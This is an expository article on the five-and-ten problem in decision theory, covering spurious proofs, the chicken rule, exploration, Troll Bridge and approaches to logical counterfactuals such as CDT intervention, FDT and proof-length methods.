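The proof-searching agent comes from *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which Vladimir Slepnev had posted on LessWrong by August 2010. He built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and on related ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A UDT agent chooses a policy for responding to observations, but if it observes nothing before acting, its policy is a single action.

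Slepnev's agent looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of sentences such as "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1,000,000". It then takes the action with the highest value found. In Newcomb's problem it proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, so it takes one box. Slepnev saw that most of these conditionals would have false antecedents, but he argued that the one with the best outcome must be correct in the ordinary sense, because the agent makes its antecedent true by acting on it.

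This argument guarantees that the agent gets what it expects from the action it takes, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is right about the actions it rejects. A reader raised this problem in the first comment, but thought it harmless for Slepnev's agent unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long. Another comment gave a reason. If the agent could prove two different values for an action it rejects, it could prove that taking the action leads to a contradiction. From that contradiction it could derive any value, including one high enough to make it take the action. Ignoring the limit on proof length, a consistent agent of this kind can therefore prove only one value for each action. In the simple five-and-ten universe, the value it proves for taking the $10 is correct.

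The first comment also described a probabilistic version of the danger. In its example, the world returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent consults a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. The function gives 99% probability to "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1" and to "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5, and both statements are true. The commenter had once hoped to judge such functions by how much probability they gave to false statements, but this function would pass that test.

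Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and a user called orthonormal asked for a formal example, and Slepnev posted one under his forum name, cousin_it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside. The agent checks the proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Otherwise, the agent solves the problem itself. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

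A second program, Q, supplies the proof by searching all possible proofs until it finds one of the sentence X: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof, and the agent checks it and takes action 1, which makes X true. The proof system can itself prove that X is true if X is provable, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore gets 5, even though it accepted only a valid proof.

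Nesov explained in the comments that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in which proofs it rejects. An ordinary search accepts any proof that settles the matter, while Q rejects the natural ones until it finds a specific one. Checking that each proof is valid doesn't protect the agent from this kind of selection, so whoever supplies the proofs can steer the agent without telling it anything false. Q would be slow, however, because it goes through every proof in order, which takes exponential time. cousin_it asked whether someone could build the required proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem, and one reader offered a sketch.

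### Search order and harder universes

A designer can remove both the hostile supplier and the favoured action. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof of what taking each bill leads to, and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the natural proof uses only two lines of the universe's code.

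That advantage disappears when the universe is harder to analyse. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation, always with the same result, before it pays out the $10. A natural proof has to follow the calculation to the end. A spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs to show that the agent doesn't take the $10, which implies that taking the $10 leads to $0. As the calculation gets longer, so does the natural proof, while the spurious proof stays about the same length and eventually becomes the shorter one.

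cousin_it had described the same effect in 2012 and added a twist. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the spurious proof still leads the agent to action 1, which is now the right choice. So an agent that relies on such a proof takes action 1 whatever the calculation would have shown, and a good result is no evidence that it reasoned well.

The case against shortest-first search is less secure than the case against the agent with a favoured action. In the original example, any proof with x > y makes the agent take the $5, so "if P is provable, P is true" follows directly from its code. This doesn't follow for a shortest-first agent, which might find a different proof earlier and take the other bill. orthonormal asked in 2012 whether someone could write a universe in which a chosen spurious proof is guaranteed to come first. cousin_it did not know, and found gaps in another reader's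 attempts. Demski and Garrabrant assert that the shortest proof will be spurious in a sufficiently difficult universe, but don't derive it. In any case, short proofs are not a reliable sign of a sound counterfactual, as *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues with a constructed example.

In a comment on *Decision Theory* (2018), abramdemski and Garrabrant's forum version of the same argument, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed an agent that always keeps a tiny probability ε of taking each bill. If the agent proved that the $10 was worth nothing, it would expect 5 − 5ε from mostly taking the $5. It would actually get 5 + 5ε on average, so the proof could not make itself true. A spurious proof can still return through another agent.

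Garrabrant answered with a case in which the agent has a twin with identical code. The twin faces the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the twins act alike, which is a reason to take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which is a reason to take the $5. If the agent takes the $5 by default when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, and the proof about the twin comes true. Gurkenglas replied that the agent could not prove that the twins act alike, since each has its own random element. This reply works only if the random elements are independent.

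The best-known direct remedy is the chicken rule, which makes the agent take an action as soon as it proves that it will not.

### What the example is meant to show

Demski and Garrabrant do not present the five-and-ten problem as a prediction. They write that they certainly do not imagine future AI systems written in second-order logic, and they decline to connect puzzles of this kind directly to particular failures of real systems. The programs above are not evidence of such a connection either, since their designers chose the code to make the failure easy to prove.

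Demski and Garrabrant think the example exposes a confusion about what "the consequences of an action" means for an agent that is part of the world. A reader can see that the $10 is better by removing one agent from the universe, putting in another and comparing the payoffs. To do this, the reader has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, a division that the agent inside doesn't start with. Demski and Garrabrant consider making that division most of the work of solving the problem.

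They take seriously the possibility that no counterfactual is objectively correct and that agents invent them. But they don't think this would resolve the puzzle, because people do manage to choose the $10, and a theory of choice should explain how. In the forum discussion, Demski suggested that formal programs run into trouble most easily when they reason about themselves fully, as natural parts of the world. A programmer can avoid this by giving the program a separate way to reason about itself, but then the theory assumes the boundary it was supposed to explain.

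## Keeping the agent uncertain about what it will do

An agent that proves the $10 bill is worth nothing can also prove that it will not take that bill. Designers have therefore tried to stop the agent from establishing that it will avoid an action. They use the chicken rule for agents that reason with proofs. Agents that learn from experience instead explore, taking each action with some small probability, whatever the action's estimated value.

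### How the chicken rule works

Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 and phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev built an agent around it later that year, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the oracle also tells the agent whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. The agent then follows three steps:

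1. If S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a value u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u".
3. Return the action with the highest value.

Suppose S is sound, meaning it proves only true sentences. If S proved that the agent will not take the $10, step 1 would make the agent take it, and S would have proved something false. So S contains no such proof, and the same argument covers every other action. A sound agent therefore never has to act on step 1.

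The chicken rule blocks the five-and-ten proof. S can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields $0, the two conditionals would imply that the agent does not take the $10, which S cannot prove. The agent therefore finds only the correct value for each bill and takes the $10. The Löbian argument depended on the premise that the spurious sentence would be true if it were provable. Under the chicken rule, a proof of that sentence would lead the agent to take the $10, making the sentence false.

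PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, but it cannot prove this agent's action because the agent uses an oracle, which answers questions that no ordinary program can settle. An agent without an oracle can still apply the rule to every proof up to some length. A proof that it avoids the $10 may then exist, but it must be longer than any proof the agent checks, because the agent would have taken the $10 if it had found one.

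The drawback of this rule is that S cannot prove that step 1 never applies, so S can never exclude the possibility that the agent is about to play chicken. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "A() ≠ a", so a proof that step 1 never applies would amount to a proof that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem forbids.

This matters even when nobody is trying to trick the agent. Two agents might have the same code, except that in step 1 one checks the $5 first and the other checks the $10 first. If S were inconsistent, each would take the bill it checked first. S cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the two agents act alike, even if they always do. Slepnev's agent also gives up if S proves no value for some action, which he says often happens in asymmetric games.

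In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) examined whether a different search could avoid spurious proofs without the rule. For each action, the agents go through a list of possible payoffs in order and accept the first one they can prove. This is either the true payoff or the first one on the list, because an agent that can prove a wrong payoff can also prove that it will not take the action, and from that it can prove every payoff on the list, including the first.

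Suppose the list for the $10 bill starts with $0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with $5. Benson-Tilsen's theorem then implies that the agent takes the $5. The only order that guarantees the best result in every universe of this kind puts the highest possible payoff first on every list. Under that order, an agent that proved it would not take the $10 would also prove that the $10 bill yields the maximum, and would take it. This amounts to the chicken rule, so these simple agents have no alternative to it. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and leaves open whether an agent that could edit its code would delete the rule.

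### From proofs to probabilities

EDT cannot value an action that has probability 0, so an EDT agent needs a similar safeguard. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, connects the chicken rule to exploration through four versions:

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Proof-based chicken rule | Take an action if you prove that you will not take it |
| Zero-probability chicken rule | Take an action if its probability is 0 |
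| Epsilon-chicken | Take an action if its probability is below a small number ε |
| Epsilon-exploration | Take an action at random with probability ε |

The first two versions are equivalent if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly what it can disprove. Epsilon-chicken extends the safeguard to very unlikely actions, because the agent has little experience of them and probably estimates their consequences poorly. Epsilon-exploration has nearly the same effect, but takes its randomness from an outside source instead of the agent's own probabilities.

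Moving from proofs to probabilities raises a possible problem. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, the zero-probability rule may guarantee only that an action's probability is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every ordinary positive number.

Exploration also addresses a learning problem, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* sums up as "untaken actions are not observable". A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it finds proofs. An agent that uses one to choose between the two bills may never learn to take the $10, because it never sees what happens when it does. *Passing Troll Bridge* disputes the original proof of this claim, but suggests that the right order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either bill.

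Suppose an agent usually takes the $5 but explores by taking the $10 in 1% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, it takes the $10 about ten times and receives $10 each time. Once it has learned to prefer the $10, exploring the $5 in 1% of rounds costs it an average of only five cents a round.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might conclude that taking the $10 bill yields $10 only in exploratory rounds. They therefore suggest a form of epsilon-chicken, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

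### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

A real agent's ordinary uncertainty about what it will do is often too small to solve the problem. Even an agent that knows its code perfectly has some uncertainty, because it cannot be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% confident it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. If a spurious proof leads it to value the $10 bill at $0 there, and it correctly values the bill at $10 in the remaining 5%, its overall estimate for the $10 is only 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, so it takes the $5.

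Doubt about hardware can also distort an action's value. Suppose the agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the chance of its turning right for that reason is one in a million. Turning left is worth 5, while turning right is worth 10 to a healthy agent and −100 to a damaged one. EDT then values turning right at −100.

Exploration fixes this particular estimate. If the healthy agent also turns right at random 1% of the time, damage accounts for only about one right turn in 10,000. The estimated value of turning right rises to about 9.99, and the agent learns to turn right. So the agent needs some chance of taking each action in circumstances like those where it would choose that action deliberately.

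Random exploration does not always provide such circumstances. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal even when they could get away with it, and either judges character very well or can read the applicant's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The agent therefore learns that stealing is worthwhile. But if it starts to steal on purpose, the interviewer will see that it can't be trusted.

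The agent's data accurately describe the result of stealing unpredictably, but this differs from the result of being the kind of agent that steals. The same problem appears whenever something in the environment predicts or resembles the agent, as in Newcomb's problem.

Slepnev had encountered a version of it in 2011, when a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested giving every copy of the agent a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. In that post's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a copy of the agent to decide whether to fill the box. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes. If random replacement makes only the acting copy take one box, that box is empty, but if it makes both copies take one box, the box holds $1,000,000. Slepnev replied that the method works only if the copies share their randomness, which he considered unrealistic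 when the copies are separate agents.

### Two objections to the chicken rule

The chicken rule responds only to proofs about the agent's action, but the agent may be able to prove other facts that accompany the action. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before it chooses the bill with that number, and never pictures one at any other time. A scan of its brain shows that it will picture a 5. Its design also shows that if it took the $10, it would first picture a 10. So if it took the $10, it would picture both numbers, which contradicts its picturing only one. The agent can use this contradiction to prove any payoff for the $10 without first proving which bill it takes. A perfect predictor's forecast could play the same role as the mental picture.

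This objection matters more for some agents than for others. The facts about the picture jointly imply that the agent does not take the $10. Slepnev's oracle covers every consequence of S, so if S proved all these facts, his agent would take the $10, and S would be unsound. An agent with a limited search is less protected, because it might find the proof about the payoff before the proof about its own action. The rule also does not protect an agent that learns about the picture from a scan and applies the rule only to what S proves. The objection also shows that the rule excludes one contradiction but does not define what makes a counterfactual correct.

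A second objection concerns modal UDT, a version of UDT written in the logic of provability. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks each action in turn and takes the first one it can prove yields that payoff. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that modal UDT has no explicit chicken step, but its search has a similar effect. If modal UDT proved that it would not take the first action on its list, it would also prove that this action yields the best payoff, and so would take that action.

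Now change the $10 bill so that it pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it. If there is such a proof, the bill pays nothing. The $5 bill always pays $5. Since PA proves only truths about numbers, any agent that actually takes the $10 gets $10. But a modal UDT agent that uses PA and checks the $10 bill first takes the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", and suppose the agent takes the $10.
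2. PA can easily prove that taking the $5 yields $5, so the search ends there at the latest. The agent could have taken the $10 only if PA had proved that this bill yields $10 or $5.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for the $10 bill, so it proves that the agent does not take it.
4. Because of that proof, the bill pays nothing.
5. So if "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

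The safeguard prevents the original spurious proof but leads the agent to a new mistake. Among the cases PA cannot rule out, this agent takes the $10 only where PA "proves" that it does not, and those are exactly the cases in which the bill is worthless. None of them could be real unless PA were unsound, but the agent uses them to judge what the $10 is worth.

Intuitively, the agent would have received $10 if it had taken the $10, so the example isn't rigged to punish whatever the agent does. A designer can build a problem of that kind for any agent, but there the agent would have been punished whichever action it took. The agent in this example also gets no warning. If a payoff depended directly on whether PA is consistent, the agent would find no proof of the payoff and could recognise its ignorance. Here it proves exactly one payoff for each bill and chooses the better one by its own standard.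 Reasoning in a stronger system than PA would help only until someone built the same problem around that system.

### Troll Bridge

The best-known problem of this kind is Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth +10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

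In the logical version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It avoids the usual spurious proofs in the same way as modal UDT. PA can nevertheless prove that crossing is disastrous:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
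2. Because of the way the agent chooses, PA must also have proved that crossing yields +10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows vacuously that crossing yields +10, so PA proves this too. PA can also verify from the code that an agent with such a proof crosses. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has now proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
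6. So if "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it wades through the stream. But if PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the bridge is safe, and a program that crossed without reasoning would get +10.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski criticizes this agent for being certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't fault it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. A commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on its default, and that the troll's rule can be changed to suit a different default.

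In the probabilistic version, the agent can act without a proof, so a need for proof can't explain its behavior. This agent uses evidential decision theory (EDT) and is certain of everything it can prove. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to not crossing. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays if the two are equal. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

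Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It cannot have crossed because of expected value, since it would have valued crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It must have followed the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference to this proof. If the agent lost only 0.000001 by being blown up, it would still refuse to cross, though it could gain 10. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it thought the bridge more than 99.99999% likely to explode, but this agent has become certain of the bad outcome. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help either, since the troll can also punish crossing after a tie.

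One commenter thought that an agent uncertain about logic would avoid the problem, because it might estimate a 99% chance that crossing yields +10 and cross without a proof. Demski answered that this works only until the agent finds the Löbian proof. If it respects the proofs it finds, it will then become certain that crossing is bad.

### Crossing safely, then stopping

To test whether an agent could learn from experience that the bridge is safe, Demski considers one that faces the bridge repeatedly and occasionally explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Since a coin toss is not a good reason to cross, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring, and also if PA is inconsistent. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would cross only while exploring or because of the chicken rule, and either would lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the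 agent can again prove that crossing is bad.

The most surprising case is an exploring agent that relies on a logical inductor. According to *Troll Bridge*, it may cross for a long time, collect +10 reliably and seem to have learned that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing, despite all its favourable experience.

This result is less secure than the others, because Demski omits the derivation as too complicated. *Passing Troll Bridge* gives it some support. It describes a loophole in the standard form of logical induction that "appears to allow converging to failure on Troll Bridge", and proposes a modified form. How the inductor treats a new proof probably matters a lot. A logical inductor works like a market in which many simple traders bet on sentences. If the price of a sentence jumps to 100% as soon as someone proves it, even a rich trader that favours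 crossing can lose its influence at once.

An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can also fail to cross. If the troll punishes every exploratory crossing, the agent may reasonably conclude that the bridge is dangerous. But it will cross if it starts out optimistic enough. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers a harsher troll that also punishes optimism not based on experience. No agent can then get the first successful crossing it needs, so staying off the bridge is no longer foolish.

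### Is the agent's reasoning mistaken?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think that the agent reasons correctly. One of them explains the logical version this way. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up. On this reading, the agent has correctly understood what kind of agent it is, and an observer who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

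Demski objects that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent by choosing whether to cross. He compares this to the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to EDT, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of a fault in the agent. A commenter who shared his view accepted that the observer should expect an explosion, but argued that the agent should decide by considering only what its crossing would cause.

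Defenders reply that it isn't absurd to say the agent controls PA's consistency. If the agent's code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, then PA proves a false sentence. Demski grants that this has some appeal, but still finds it absurd that the bridge would certainly collapse, particularly when the agent believes this only because it believes it. He has said that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for them to think they control PA's consistency.

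He also tried an example from chess, in which a player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players move their queens into danger, and that a poor player would bungle the moves that follow, so she rejects the move. Demski's opponent in the discussion answered that a weak player may have good reason to think this way, for instance if her skill varies from day to day and a strange move is a sign that she is playing badly that day.

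Demski conceded this and said he might come to see the proof-based agent the same way. But he held that the reasoning becomes circular if the player thinks the move is foolish only because she expects to blunder afterwards, and expects to blunder only because the move is foolish. He thinks the probabilistic agent reasons this way, since it had no earlier reason to consider crossing foolish and could have crossed as a calculated risk.

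The probabilistic version is better evidence of an error in reasoning, but weaker evidence about ordinary choices. In the logical version, the consistency of PA is fixed, so the payoff depends only on what the agent does. The agent therefore loses 10 in an ordinary problem, though its caution is defensible. In the probabilistic version, the payoff depends on why the agent crosses, so a procedure could fail there and still choose well whenever only its action matters.

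### Ways around the proof

One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the Löbian proof, or return to an earlier state of belief after finding it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. If it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful, it would also have no way to discover the mistake. An agent that returns to an earlier state must remember enough to avoid the same path, and from that it may work out what it was meant to forget.

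The agent could also follow logic less strictly. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that this can block the proof, but calls the approach "worryingly unprincipled" because improving the agent's logical reasoning would then lead it to make worse choices. Demski prefers to let the agent learn counterfactuals from experience, even where they conflict with what it can prove.

Every version of Troll Bridge that Demski regards as a real failure depends on some form of the chicken rule. Troll Bridge arose as a counterexample to a related proposal, that an agent should trust whichever conditional about an action has the shortest proof. But removing the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. A designer who removed the rule would need another way to exclude those proofs, perhaps a full account of what would follow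 from an action that the agent's own code rules out.

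## Evaluating an action the agent knows it will not take

A designer can also let the program learn that it will take the $5, but fix how the program values the $10. The program must then evaluate an action that its own code rules out. People often reason about impossible cases easily. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, uses the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the Internet would fail, and that claim would still seem right after someone had proved that P does not equal NP. Formal logic can't explain why, because a provably false statement implies every other statement. An agent therefore needs a rule for what to change and what to hold fixed when it imagines taking the other action.

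### Intervening on the action

The version of CDT based on Judea Pearl's causal graphs has a rule for evaluating an action the agent knows it will not take. The agent finds the node for its action, cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets the node to the action it wants to evaluate, and works out the effects. Everything the action does not cause stays as it was.

The causal graph of the five-and-ten problem has an arrow from the program's code to its action and another from the action to the payoff. To value the $10, the program cuts the first arrow, sets the action to "take the $10" and applies the universe's payoff rule, which gives $10. Learning "I take the $5" doesn't change this value, because the intervention overrides it. The program values the $5 at $5 and takes the $10, so its belief that it would take the $5 was false. A bad forecast could have produced that belief, but a sound proof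 search could not.

In Troll Bridge, the agent's action does not affect whether PA is consistent, so the agent keeps its existing opinion about that. If it assigns probability q to PA being consistent, crossing is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. Staying is worth 0, so the agent crosses if q is above one half. It also does not need a chicken rule, so a troll that punishes crossing because of that rule never acts. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* reaches the same conclusion for any theory that keeps counterfactuals separate from conditional probabilities, and reports that Sam Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT.

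The rule requires a graph in which the action is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that an accurate model of a computer contains transistors, not a node labelled "action". Simplifying the model can discard something important. For example, a machine might overheat if it chooses an action that takes a lot of computation, and a graph without the transistors may not capture this.

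Determinism raises a related difficulty. If the past and the laws of nature together imply that the agent takes the $5, then one of them would have to be different for it to take the $10. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT against a dilemma that Adam Elga based on determinism. The defence relies on the fact that CDT's values can shift as the agent's beliefs about its own act change.

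### Intervening on the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein's main objection is that CDT changes too little when it evaluates an action. They consider two identical deterministic programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent holds fixed the probability p that its copy cooperates, so it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each. But the agent's calculation includes outcomes in which only one program defects, which is impossible for identical deterministic programs.

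They propose changing the output of the decision algorithm instead of one machine's physical action. In their graph, a node for the algorithm's output has arrows to everything that runs the algorithm. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this idea as functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends the output that would have the best results if the agent's decision function produced it.

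This makes no difference to the five-and-ten problem, because the algorithm controls only one action. The program sets the output to 10, leaves the payoff rule unchanged and gets the correct value of $10, whatever it has learned about its actual output.

Troll Bridge is harder, because the agent must decide which mathematical facts would change along with the output. If PA's consistency stays fixed, crossing is worth 20q − 10, as before. But suppose the algorithm actually outputs "stay". PA proves this, since it can prove the output of any program that halts. If the agent supposes that the output is "cross" and keeps both PA's existing proofs and PA's ability to prove what programs output, then PA proves both "stay" and "cross", so PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. The theory must include a reason for changing PA's proofs about the algorithm without changing PA's consistency. Soares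 and Fallenstein leave open which laws of logic an impossible output would violate and what else would change as a result.

### Ranking consequences by the length of their proofs

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could answer this question. Suppose PA proves both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it does not get $10". Under the conjecture, if the first proof is much shorter, getting $10 is a genuine consequence of taking the $10. This method keeps the axioms fixed, adds the action as an assumption, and accepts conclusions that have short proofs, rather than changing a model of the world.

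In the simple five-and-ten universe, this method gives the right answer because the natural proof needs only two lines of code. But the result depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. If it adds "I take the $5" to its axioms, assuming that it takes the $10 produces an immediate contradiction, and "I get $0" follows in another step or two. That proof is about as short as the natural one. To use the method, the agent would have to measure proofs from axioms that leave out what it knows about its action.

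The published counterexample, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, needs no such extra axiom. In it, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. It gets 10, so PA is consistent.
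2. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it. So PA proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, which happens only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10, because the agent would act on such a proof, and steps 3 to 5 would again make PA inconsistent. The conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would have yielded 0. Since PA is consistent, nearly everyone would expect 10. *Troll Bridge* retells this example with a story and different payoffs, so the conjecture fails there too.

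The conjecture still fails if the agent checks only proofs up to length n. PA can then also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n, while the length of the misleading proof grows only with the logarithm of n.

According to the diagnosis of the counterexample, step 2 reasons "causally backwards", from the agent's action to the proof that must have caused it. Pearl's method prevents this by cutting the causal arrows that point into the action. Logicians have no equally clear way to make such a cut in a proof, because a valid argument can go from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect.

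*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding the facts that the agent wants to hold fixed. It starts from "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1", which contradict each other. The payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the universe's code, while a proof that the payoff is 0 is longer because it has to go through Gödel's theorem. The method gives a statement a value near 1 if its proof is much shorter than the proof of its negation, so it strongly favours 10. This resolves the original counterexample, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to the new version.

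Even where the revised method works, it gives clear answers only if the contradiction is hard to find. The post compares this to imagining that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A mathematician can explore that assumption for a long time before reaching a contradiction, because the theorem's proof is long. An agent that already knows it will take the $5 can reach a contradiction in very few steps, so the method gives "the $10 bill pays $10" a value well short of 1.

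Another attempt, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a logical inductor. The resulting values cannot always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and each of the four statements of the form "one of these three events happens" has a value of one half. These values sum to 2, but their probabilities would have to sum to 3, because each event makes three of the statements true. A trader could exploit a market restricted to ordinary probabilities, so the post replaces them with a looser kind of valuation.

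### Giving the universe a slot for the agent

A simpler repair, proposed on LessWrong, is to write the universe as a program with a slot for an agent. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent builds a substitute that acts just like itself except that it always takes the $10 in this situation. It puts the substitute in the slot, leaves the rest of the universe's code unchanged, and looks for a proof of the resulting payoff.

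The substitute actually takes the $10, so a sound proof system can prove only that it gets $10. The agent may also know that it will itself take the $5, but that is a fact about a different program. The proposal's author claims that this removes the spurious proof regardless of the agent's default action or search order, but had not checked this with a theorem prover.

If we put a substitute that always crosses into the Troll Bridge program, PA cannot prove that the substitute crosses safely, since this would prove PA's consistency. If PA is sound, it cannot prove that the bridge explodes either. An agent that requires proofs will find no value for crossing and must use its default, but it won't become wrongly certain of an explosion. An agent that uses probabilities can value crossing at 20q − 10 and cross.

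A commenter pointed out that this is essentially CDT's intervention, so it may fail on problems that updateless theories were meant to solve. In the author's example, the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program, and each can read the other's code. The opponent cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. A substitute that always cooperates doesn't meet this condition, so the agent concludes that its opponent will defect whatever it does, and it defects too. The author accepts this drawback because the method is meant to treat an agent that reliably makes a choice like one that committed to it in advance.

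### Counterfactuals that need not follow proofs

Abram Demski questions whether there is a correct procedure for calculating counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he compares them to probabilities. The axioms of probability do not determine how likely rain is, but they exclude some combinations of beliefs. He suggests treating an agent's counterfactual beliefs as similarly subjective and looking for the rules that make them coherent.

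The most permissive version mainly requires that if the agent believes an action would have a certain result, and it takes that action, the result must occur. The agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual value. When it learns "I take the $5", its belief about the $5 has to match what then happens, but its belief about the $10 can stay the same, even if the agent finds a proof that seems to contradict that belief.

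This blocks the Troll Bridge argument. Suppose an agent believes that crossing would yield 10 and staying would yield 0. Even if it had proved that crossing yields −10, it could still value crossing at 10 and cross for that reason. The troll would then not destroy the bridge, and the agent would get 10. Proving that crossing yields −10 would therefore not make it true, so Löb's theorem no longer provides such a proof.

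Critics object that an agent shouldn't keep a belief after proving it wrong. Demski answers that the agent would never find this proof, because the argument for its existence has failed. The agent's counterfactuals and its conditional expectations can agree in every real situation and differ only in hypothetical ones. He also considers a troll that punishes any difference between the two. Such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT doesn't cross. No agent could then benefit from crossing, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

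### Results on the two problems

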